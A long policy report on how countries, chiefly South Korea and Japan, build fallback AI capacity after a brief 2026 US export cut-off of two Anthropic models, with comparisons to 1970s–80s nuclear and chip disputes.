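Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's weights page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least ten chips, and more to leave room for users' requests. The 10,000 chips in the example could run at most about 1,000 copies, and could not train a successor at the same time. Each copy can answer many people at once, but Nvidia estimates that AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, produce up to 15 times as much output as ordinary applications.

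A government that waited for a crisis to rent more chips for this purpose might not find enough. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that worldwide demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If several countries lost access to American models at once, they would all be competing for the same spare chips.

### Starting from someone else's model

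Downloading a nearly finished capability is normal in AI but has no legal counterpart in nuclear weapons. At 10 gigabits per second, the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about forty minutes to download. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that governments can customize such a model and run it on their own systems, and its developer cannot then switch it off.

Moonshot's own work suggests how much further training can add. The company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which it had released in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. Three months later, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, although the frontier had moved in the meantime. Another country could start from the same published weights, but without the team that made them, it should expect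 a smaller gain.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail vary a good deal:

- From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or six on a stricter test. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three.
- In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind, as CAISI reported.
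- In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on hacking and related skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 of them and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The likely reason, according to Epoch AI, is that the makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Leading American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so every published figure probably understates the gap. For a country planning its defense, three months is optimistic, and six to eight would be a safer assumption, especially for unusual work.

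The lag also depends on the task. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of building web pages, but in the same month it scored 32.2 percent on hacking skills, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI explained that the score was uncertain because it came from a single test with 41 tasks. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness, which is plausible because a model trained on another model's answers may learn little about tasks the other refuses to do. By October, however, Franzen listed software security among the strengths of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

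As American allies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have political reasons to avoid Chinese models. A government that refused to build its emergency reserve on one would have to start from the best American open-weight model. In early December that was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly three months further behind than the Chinese model Kimi. The government would also depend on foreign companies to keep releasing models. It could keep the versions it had already downloaded, but would have no right to later ones.

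### Why no number plays the part of 8 kilograms

The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium because the physics of a bomb does not change. The obvious equivalent threshold for AI is an amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act already uses one, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A training-compute threshold does not stay useful for long, as two models in Epoch AI's database show. Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, scored 147 on Epoch's index of overall capability in July 2025. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute and below the European threshold. Some of that difference may come from tuning to public tests, and the compute estimate for Grok 4 is rough. But even if the real ratio were only twenty to one,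 a limit that covered Grok 4 would have missed an equally capable model half a year later.

Compute is also hard to measure from outside. When Epoch AI tried to list every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so it had to infer the compute from how well the models performed. Counting chips avoids that problem but does not show whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Raw speed is also a poor guide to how many users a cluster can serve because, as Bogaart and colleagues point out, performance in running models can improve much more than speed alone suggests.

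A definition of AI breakout time must therefore specify, besides the stock of chips, the level of capability, the date of the frontier it refers to, the number of people the model must serve, and whether the country may start from published weights. With 10,000 modern chips and a downloaded model, a competent team could have a useful fallback within weeks. Building a comparable model from scratch would take the same team most of a year, including the experiments, the ninety-day run and the training that follows. A country without such a team could take much longer, even with the same chips.

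## South Korea's AI program after the American cut-off of June 2026

From June 12 to June 30, 2026, foreign citizens could not use two of the best American AI models unless the US government allowed it. Ward-Jackson and McBride had warned of this kind of cut-off a month earlier. Allies had no more protection from it than anyone else. South Korean officials now cite it as a reason to build their own frontier model, although the country had started a national program the year before.

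### The order and its withdrawal

The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April, Anthropic let only selected companies and agencies use an early version, so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic had released Fable, a weaker version with stronger safeguards, to the public.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a private notice telling a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced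 AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere could access the models, including foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The department acted after Amazon and other companies warned that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use the models for attacks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

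On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 "trusted partners" use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. All the partners were American companies and agencies, and the letter did not mention Fable. Four days later he withdrew all the restrictions. By July 1 Fable was available to the public worldwide, and Anthropic was working with the government to give partners abroad access to Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

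The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a poor fit for a worldwide license requirement. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but a lawsuit usually takes much longer than eighteen days, so the courts offer a foreign government little protection from a sudden cut-off.

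### How allies reacted

Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The G7 discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. The scheme would help the countries it included, but Chatham House points out that it would give others more reason to fear falling behind. The think tank also argues that shutting out allied governments' AI safety institutes leaves the United States less prepared for a cross-border crisis.

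South Korea, which is not in the G7, may have been part of the reason for American caution. According to Semafor, US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. If that is right, South Korea's alliance with the United States did not guarantee that Washington would trust South Korean companies with the technology.

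The South Korean government's most direct response was a small plan to train existing South Korean models on security data and produce a specialist cybersecurity model by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, described the plan on July 16. It resembles the European idea of a "good enough" fallback, since it adapts models the country already has to a task for which it had just lost the best foreign tool.

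### The national model project

Those existing models came from the national AI foundation model project, a contest the government launched in 2025. (A foundation model is a general model that others can adapt to particular uses.) The project originally aimed to reach about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams started, and the government eliminates some at each stage so that the others can have more chips. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and a startup, Motif Technologies, joined later. On August 18 the government eliminated Motif too, leaving teams led by LG AI Research, the telecommunications company SK Telecom and the startup Upstage.

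Each of the three teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. Ahn Se-jun (2026) reports in the Korean news outlet iNews24 that renting about 1,000 of these chips for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million).

The best independent evidence of the models' quality comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported that all four models scored above 31 in the August results. Motif's model scored 47, which ranked it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Even Motif would have met the 95 percent aim only if the world's best model scored below 50. If the weakest of the four scored close to 31, it had about two-thirds of Motif's score and fell far short of the aim.

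Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points in the contest that eliminated Motif. Experts awarded 35 and users 25, and the ministry marked Motif down on its model's usability and range of applications. Critics had suggested that some teams had tuned their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorization. Motif's elimination seems strange if the purpose was to get as close as possible to the frontier, but the scoring makes sense for a government that wants its companies and agencies to use South Korean AI. The country's latent capability depends more on its most capable team, whether or not that team wins a contest. Motif's engineers and model still exist, and the government could use them in an emergency if the company survives without this support.

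By October, officials accepted that the original aim had become harder to reach. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said the government and the companies agreed that global competition had entered a new phase with the preview of Mythos in April. Two finalists from the national project are due in February 2027. The government will continue to support them, but with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

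### A separate attempt at the frontier

The second project is much larger and should begin in March 2027. According to Nam Hyun-woo (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, Ryu said the companies had told the ministry they could not compete at the frontier unless the government pooled its resources instead of dividing them among rivals.

| | National model project | Frontier project |
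|---|---|---|
| Start | 2025 | March 2027, as planned |
| Aim | First 95 percent of leading performance, now closer to leading open-weight models and wider use in industry | A model that can compete with the world's best |
| Teams | Three now, two from February 2027 | Open competition, winners not yet known |
| Chips | About 1,000 B200 chips per team | 10,000 Rubin chips |
| Government money | About 40 billion won per team for six months of chip rental | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares |
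| Private money | The teams' own spending | Companies must match the state's investment |

Seo Hyo-bin (2026), also in iNews24, gives the breakdown from September's budget proposal. The ministry wanted 3.85 trillion won for the chips, 800 billion for about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality data, and 25 billion for training top researchers. The total is 4.675 trillion won, which is probably why some reports give it as 4.6 trillion and others as 4.7 trillion.

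The chip budget works out at about $285,000 per chip, more than three times the cost suggested by Amazon's Indiana data center. The newest chips cost more, and the budget may also have to cover buildings, networking and several years of running costs. Ten thousand of the newest chips could in principle complete a ninety-day training run nearly as large as Grok 4's, so the government is buying enough for a serious attempt.

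South Korea is spending far less on people. The 25 billion won for researchers is about half of one percent of the total, although experienced people are among the hardest resources for a newcomer to get. The real imbalance is smaller, because the companies will pay their own engineers and other parts of the budget support universities. Still, analysts Park Chan-kyong consulted listed large-scale training among the country's persistent weaknesses, along with AI software and computing capacity.

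The project is small by American standards. Amazon's Indiana data center cost about $35 billion, ten times the South Korean government's whole contribution. Private money would narrow the gap, but an opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, put the total at 16 trillion won (about $12 billion), including 11 trillion from companies, which is about a third of the cost of the Indiana site. South Korea would therefore have to do much more with each chip than its American rivals, as some Chinese developers have done, or accept a model somewhat behind theirs. The government seems to expect to be behind at first. President Lee Jae-myung says he wants world-leading performance, but the nearer target in Nam's account is the best Chinese open-weight models, which are months behind the frontier.

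### What parliament approved in December

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2, the legal deadline, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions, according to Park Yun-ho (2026) in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The main dispute was over a new Future Fund for the extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. The opposition wanted to use that revenue to repay government debt, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The two sides agreed to create the fund but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.

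The government had planned to pay for the frontier project through this fund, according to the Korean newspaper Edaily (2026), so the cut could have hurt the project. But the science ministry kept its whole AI budget of 9.4 trillion won, including 4.6 trillion for the chips, data and researchers, Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in the technology outlet ZDNet Korea. So the government's share of the money is in place.

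The organization was much less settled in the fall. Bae told parliament on October 23 that the ministry had first planned to give the work to the national project's two finalists. It changed the plan because giving more than 10,000 chips to two companies would have looked like favoritism, according to a second report by Seo (2026). It decided to hold an open competition and buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public could share in the profits. Bae had not decided whether to set up a special company to do this. Yoo Sun-hee (2026), in the Korean outlet Newsway, complained that month that companies still did not know how the government would choose them or what they could expect in return.

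Some experts doubt that South Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public agencies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, leaving little use for the other. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say exactly what it means by a frontier model and how long building one will take, because the frontier will have moved by next year. Both spoke to Lee Gyu-lee (2026) for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Choi's concern is the more serious one, because the chips have to arrive and the winners have to learn to work together before they can train anything. By then, a model that matches today's best may still be good enough as insurance but no longer be at the frontier.

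### Memory chips, and what Seoul still has to buy

American companies badly need the high-bandwidth memory that South Korea makes, which gives it an advantage in AI that it never had in nuclear technology. An AI processor works only as fast as data can reach it, so Nvidia places stacks of this memory beside each one. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron is the other large producer. Nvidia's Rubin chips use the memory too, so when the government buys 10,000 of them, it will probably be buying back some that was made in South Korea.

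So far, money has been the clearest benefit. Stan (2026) reports in *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'* that taxes from the chip boom will pay for most of the Future Fund, which the government originally set at 162.3 trillion won. She also reports that the government expects its deficit to shrink from 3.9 percent of national income to 0.1 percent in 2027, even with a record budget. South Korea can therefore pay for an AI program with its earnings from supplying other countries' AI programs.

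Seoul could, in theory, threaten to withhold memory chips if Washington cut off its access to models or processors. Few people would believe the threat, because two of the country's biggest companies would lose some of their best customers, Micron would gain, and the government would lose the revenue that pays for its own AI project. The memory factories also rely on American, Japanese and Dutch machines, which gives the United States and its partners a way to retaliate. The memory industry did not protect South Korea in June. The order covered South Koreans like everyone else, and none of the first trusted partners was a South Korean company. American officials might hesitate more over a longer cut-off aimed at South Korea alone, since a serious dispute could disrupt the memory supply for American data centers.

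South Korea depends on Nvidia for AI processors, which the company designs in the United States and has made mostly in Taiwan. South Korean companies also design AI chips, and Upstage works with one of these companies, FuriosaAI. The 2027 budget includes money to develop more, but the government chose Nvidia's chips for the frontier project. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the president's AI strategy council day to day, has named slow permits for data centers as another obstacle.

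Buying chips still leaves South Korea less exposed than renting access to a foreign model. Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable for every user within about a day, but chips already in South Korean data centers would keep working if Washington stopped sales of new ones. The project therefore reduces the risk that South Korea suddenly loses the ability to run and train models. It does little to prevent a gradual decline, because without new chips the country would work more slowly than rivals with newer hardware.

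### Insurance, industrial policy or leverage

Ha has argued most clearly for the project as insurance. He formerly led AI research at Naver Cloud, whose team was eliminated from the national contest in January. In August he warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time. "Disparities in access to leading AI models could cause gaps in national capabilities," he said (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). President Lee has called a South Korean model a national strategic asset, and Bae cites cybersecurity threats.

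Much of the rest sounds like ordinary industrial policy. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) reported that the government presented its AI and chip spending as an answer to low economic growth. The government also plans to spend 250 billion won on a service that will give the whole population chatbots and AI agents built on South Korean models. This includes renting about 2,000 B200 chips, which an official said could serve 10 million users a day. The same chips could run a fallback model in an emergency, so the service would also strengthen the insurance. The elimination of Motif suggests that insurance and industrial policy conflict more over which team to support.

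Officials do not present the project as leverage over the United States. Their predecessors could bargain over the French reprocessing plant because Washington wanted it canceled, but a threat to build an AI model would win concessions only if the United States wanted to prevent it. A working model could still give South Korea some bargaining power, because another cut-off would do less damage and Washington would gain less by threatening one.

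South Korea's program is also hard to call latent. A latent nuclear power holds back from building a weapon, while South Korea is openly trying to build a frontier model as fast as it can afford to, and so can no longer threaten to start.

### The parallel with the 1970s

South Korea's AI program resembles Park Chung Hee's weapons program in that Washington reduced something its ally relied on and Seoul pursued a national program, but this time the national effort began before the cut-off. The national model project started in 2025, and Ryu traced the need for a larger effort to April, when the world saw what Mythos could do. Park Jeong-ha told parliament that the ministry had sent a draft budget to finance officials on May 29, two weeks before the American order. The draft is not public, and it is unclear how large the frontier project was at that stage. Fear of falling behind apparently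 came before fear of a cut-off, and the cut-off then gave officials a better argument for spending the money.

The two losses also differed greatly in size. President Park thought he might have to face a North Korean invasion without American troops. In June 2026 South Korea lost two models for less than three weeks, while other American models and all the open-weight ones remained available. That could have been serious for a bank or power company in the middle of a cyberattack, but it did not threaten the country's survival. In 1975 American officials told Seoul exactly what to give up, but the order of June 2026 did not depend on anything the South Korean government did, so South Korea could do little to prevent it.

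Unlike Park's secret nuclear program, the AI program has a line in a public budget, but lawmakers have still had trouble finding out who decided on it. Bae said in October that he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the president's office, but that no minutes were kept of some early meetings, according to Seo (2026).

The greatest difference is Washington's response. The public argument in Seoul has been about favoritism, duplication and cost, with no sign of American pressure to stop. The plan also assumes that Nvidia will deliver the chips, which would be a strange assumption if the US government were trying to prevent the project. Washington is tolerating the project more than helping it, and it has an obvious commercial reason to do so, since most of the South Korean government's money would go to an American company. Its tolerance may also reflect the project's modest size,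 which has given it little reason to decide how it would respond to an ally whose model matched the best American ones, especially at cyberattacks.

If the United States did object, it could respond much as it did to the French reprocessing plant, by refusing permission for the chips and pressing other suppliers to do the same. This pressure would be most effective before the chips were delivered. Even then it would achieve less than it did in the 1970s, because South Korea had no plutonium when it gave up the French plant, whereas it already has several teams that have trained large models.

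## Japan's AI and chip capacity, and the American pressure of the 1980s

The United States has shown no sign of objecting to South Korea's AI program, but in the 1980s it objected strongly to Japan's success in computing. American officials came to see Japan's lead in memory chips and its plan to build intelligent computers as threats to American power. They responded to the computer plan with research programs of their own. They responded to the lead in memory chips by demanding minimum prices and a share of the Japanese market, and then by imposing tariffs.

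### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and respond to speech. Engineers had grouped earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to very large integrated circuits. The fifth generation was supposed to differ in its method, with programmers writing facts and rules in formal logic and many processors working through them at once to draw conclusions.

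The project caused alarm in the United States long before it produced anything. In a 1980s paper, put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), Carl Miller reported almost unanimous agreement that the United States had to keep its technical dominance in computing for national security reasons. American computer and chip companies formed a joint research company, MCC, under a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency. MCC concentrated on the areas Japan had targeted, according to Multinational Monitor (1984). Between 1983 and 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion extra on machine intelligence for military uses such as a self-driving vehicle. Roland (2002) tells the history of that program in *Strategic Computing*. Britain and the European Community also started programs, as *Project START* describes.

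The United States responded to Japan's computer project by racing to compete with it rather than by pressuring Japan to abandon it. The United States had little to withhold, since Japan had its own engineers and made its own chips.

Japan's ambitious announcement had set off a race, but the fear behind it turned out to be exaggerated. American experts who saw the Japanese machine in 1989 were impressed, but it did less with artificial intelligence than they had expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). By June 1992 Japan had spent $400 million and missed many of its goals, and the government was offering the software free to anyone, according to a news report reproduced by San José State University. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster, and the logic-based approach never led to general intelligence.

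### The 1986 agreement and the tariffs

Japan did take the lead in memory chips. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, American companies that sold chips on the open market went from 60 percent of world sales in 1975 to under 50 percent in 1985, while the Japanese share doubled from 20 to 40 percent. In DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the American share had fallen to 5 percent by 1986. American companies accused Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home, and of refusing to buy foreign chips.

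The Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986 dealt with both complaints. To stop dumping, the US Commerce Department set minimum prices for Japanese companies based on their costs, and Japan agreed to monitor its companies' prices in other countries. A confidential side letter, reproduced in The World and Japan's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), covered market share. In it, Japan recognized the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years, and said it believed this could happen.

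This wording caused years of trouble because American officials treated the figure as a promise, while the Japanese could point out that the letter also made the result depend on competition and on the foreign companies' own sales efforts. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*, the Americans reasoned that since Japanese companies had 20 percent of the US market, American companies should have the same share in Japan, where they had about 10 percent.

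On March 27, 1987, President Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese imports, saying Japan had broken the agreement. The economist Douglas Irwin (1996) notes in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that this was the first such retaliation against Japan since World War II. The tariffs applied to goods such as computers, color televisions and power tools, and covered well under one percent of American imports from Japan. Reagan lifted part of them that year, and the rest ended with a new agreement in 1991. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market first passed 20 percent in late 1992.

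Irwin attributes the agreement to well-organized chip companies and compliant government agencies, which makes it look like ordinary protectionism rather than a security measure. The Defense Department entered the dispute in February 1987, five months after the signing, when a Pentagon advisory panel warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. The security argument then had effects of its own. In March the Japanese company Fujitsu dropped its plan to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild after the secretaries of commerce and defense objected. Fairchild already belonged to a French-controlled company, so they can hardly have objected to foreign ownership alone. The Pentagon also began paying about half the cost of Sematech, a consortium for improving American chip manufacturing.

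Washington had asked South Korea to give up a reprocessing plant, but even at its most hostile toward Japan, it did not ask the Japanese to stop making advanced chips. Japan's factories were already running, and American computer makers were buying from them.

### Why Japan's chip industry shrank

Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3 percent in 1988 to 10 percent in 2019, according to a report on the chipmaker Rapidus in the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA (Wu, 2026). The 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement, which many people in Japan blame for the decline, at first helped Japanese chipmakers. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) found that the agreement's price floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so American computer makers paid more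 for memory than their Japanese competitors did. The American companies lobbied against the floor, and the two governments dropped it in 1991.

The agreement may have done more damage indirectly. High memory prices helped Samsung, which was entering the market and was not covered by the agreement. Japanese companies also had to give up some of their home market to foreign suppliers.

Other explanations fit the length of the decline better. Wu points to the split of the industry into companies such as Nvidia, which only design chips, and companies such as TSMC in Taiwan, which only make them. Japan's big electronics groups did both and were slow to change. They built memory chips to last for decades in mainframes, while buyers of personal computers wanted cheaper ones. After Japan's financial crash around 1990, the groups also invested less than Samsung did. Japan's share peaked two years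 after the agreement and was still falling long after the agreement had expired, so the agreement was probably a minor cause. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States could cripple an ally's AI industry through trade pressure.

### A national model for robots

Japan now has a second state-backed project to catch up in AI. On June 30, 2026, the industry ministry, now called METI, awarded 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) to a project led by a new company, Noetra, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026) reports that the total could reach 1 trillion yen over five years, with later payments depending on progress. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are the main members, and a national research institute, AIST, is a partner. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed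 Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) reports 44 investors.

The project is mainly meant to develop AI for machines rather than chatbots. Japanese factories hold data on wear, heat and vibration that nobody can collect from the internet, and the government hopes this will give Japan an advantage in robots. It wants Japanese companies to have more than 30 percent of the world market for AI robots by 2040, worth about 20 trillion yen, according to METI's evaluation plan for the project (2026). Noetra will start with a model for language and reasoning, add images, sound and video by fiscal 2028, and then try to build a model that understands physical space by fiscal 2030.

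METI's modest first technical target is for the initial model to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use. The best open-weight models are months behind the frontier, so Noetra could meet this target and still be well behind the leading models. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, who used to build language models at SoftBank, has nevertheless called the project a last chance for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*).

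Noetra can draw on some experience. SoftBank (2025) reported that a subsidiary had built a model with about 460 billion parameters, and it planned to sell a smaller one with 70 billion. The startup Preferred Networks, which is also lending engineers to Noetra, has trained its own models.

Independent scores for Japanese models are scarce, and the best available evidence is indirect. South Korea's Motif scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in August 2026, the best result from outside the United States and China, so no Japanese model on the index had scored higher.

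*Sakana Fugu*, from Japan's best-known AI startup, Sakana AI, advertises a system as matching Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview "without the risk of export controls". The company made these comparisons itself, and Fugu divides tasks among other developers' models. This protects customers if one supplier becomes unavailable, but it would help much less if Washington restricted all the best American models at once.

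Sakana is starting to train a model called Sawara from scratch, for use in factories, government offices and defense. A small version is due in early 2027. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, calls this kind of training the only thing the company still lacks (Faisal, 2026, *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*).

### Chips, power and people

| Computing site | Chips | Status |
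|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0, the public AI supercomputer at AIST | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | Running since January 2025 |
| SoftBank's private platform | More than 10,000 Nvidia chips of several generations | Running, as of July 2025 |
| Noetra's planned data center | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin | Construction from April 2027, operation from June 2028 |

SoftBank also rents its platform to other companies and researchers. The platform and AIST's machine give Japan enough chips within its borders to adapt and run a good open-weight model in an emergency, though not enough to serve the whole country at once.

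Noetra's data center would be a much bigger step. Under the assumptions used earlier for 10,000 Rubin chips, its 27,500 could complete a ninety-day training run of about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for Grok 4. That would be a large run today, but if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about fifty times larger than this by the time the site opens. Japan is buying nearly three times as many chips as South Korea plans to, but will get them running later, so Noetra has to begin on computers rented from Japanese providers.

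The chips also come from the United States, the country that Japan would need insurance against. NVIDIA will supply the processors and the design of the data center. The research firm IDC called the result "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence" in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026). American export controls could stop the project at any time before the chips arrive.

Money is less of a problem. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Rubin chips cost about $1.5 billion, excluding memory, networking and cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory*. The first year's public funding is larger than this estimate for the chips.

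Electricity is harder to get. The site will have 140 megawatts, about an eighth of the capacity of Amazon's data center in Indiana. Japan imports most of its energy, and many of its reactors have not restarted since the Fukushima accident. The Standard's *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech* cites scarce resources for power-hungry data centers as a reason Sakana initially avoided building a giant model. NEDO, the state agency running the Noetra project, has made low power consumption one of its main aims. It warned in its basic plan for the project (2026) that a country relying on foreign models would also have to accept however much electricity those models used.

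The supply of experienced researchers is probably Japan's tightest limit. Noetra has assembled its team largely from engineers on loan from its member companies and AIST. This brings scattered people together much more quickly than new ones could be trained, but it takes them away from the other Japanese developers. If the loans end when the project does, the team may break up just as it has learned to work together.

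### Rapidus and the materials business

Japan is spending much more on making chips than on building models. By June 2026 the government had given 2.6 trillion yen to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make the most advanced processors domestically (TechNews, 2026). In October METI planned to invest another 400 billion yen over three years (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus*, 2026).

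The Rapidus plant in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, is meant to make 2-nanometer chips. The number is a trade name for a generation of technology, not a real measurement. A pilot line started in April 2025, and in November 2026 Rapidus said it was still aiming for mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). James (2026) found in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that in July the company had a working prototype and about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume. The lack of commitments is a serious weakness because chipmakers need large orders to find and fix the faults in a new process.

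Even if Rapidus succeeds, Japan would still depend on foreign technology. Rapidus licensed its basic technology from IBM and prints its circuits with Dutch machines. Because it makes processors for other companies, it also needs somebody to design a good AI chip, and Noetra has chosen Nvidia's. Rapidus would still give Japan a domestic alternative to Taiwan for advanced processors, something neither South Korea's memory industry nor Noetra's data center provides.

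Japan is strongest in the materials and equipment used to make chips. Its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, and about half of its silicon wafers. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that apply the coating, and Lasertec makes the main machines for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced printing. These companies survived the decline of Japanese chipmaking because they could sell to whichever chipmakers succeeded, including TSMC and Samsung.

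Japan has already tried using this position as leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chipmaking chemicals, including photoresist. South Korea did not give way in the dispute while the controls were hurting it. Its factories kept running, its government and companies paid to develop other sources, and it came to depend on Japan somewhat less. Japan lifted the controls in 2023 after relations improved.

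Japan would find the same threat even harder to use against the United States. A long interruption in supply could stop production of the chips that Japan wants to buy, and Japan still relies on American protection. The materials business gives Washington a reason to avoid a serious quarrel with Tokyo, but it does not provide Japan with an AI model or help it build one faster.

### Is Japan keeping an AI option open?

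Japan's AI program resembles its nuclear industry in some ways. A civilian ministry directs it, private companies do much of the work, and an American supplier provides an essential input. The government could also redirect the program. METI's board can revise the technical goals every year, and it reviews progress every six months before releasing more money.

Some of the work already has military uses. In February 2026 METI offered about 20 billion yen for models that steer vehicles, drones and unmanned ships. In its briefing for applicants, it justified the funding on grounds of industrial competitiveness and economic security. Companies that win the money must share their results with the national model project. Software that can steer a ship through a busy strait would be useful to any navy, though none of this shows a hidden weapons program.

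The resemblance is weaker on the most important point. Japan already has the plutonium for a nuclear program. In AI it has money, industrial data and a strong supply industry, but it is still trying to obtain a competitive model and the team to improve it. Deciding tomorrow to build a frontier model would not save much time, because Japan is already trying to build a good one and the same shortages would slow the new effort.

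Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act reserves nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but no law does the same for AI. Sakana takes defense work but rules out the autonomous use of lethal force. In its defense policy, the company notes that Article 9 of the constitution already restricts offensive action by the armed forces. Article 9 limits how Japan may use a model in war but does not limit how capable the model may be.

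Japanese officials have come fairly close to describing the program as insurance. In March 2026, three months before the American cut-off, NEDO wrote that foreign governments applying their trade controls abroad could greatly affect whether a market for general models existed, and gave this as one reason for the state to commission the work. NEDO's summary of the winning proposal also mentions concern about continued supply if Japanese developers depend on foreign models. In July officials said that such dependence would weaken the economy and was a matter of economic security, according to a second report by Wu (2026).

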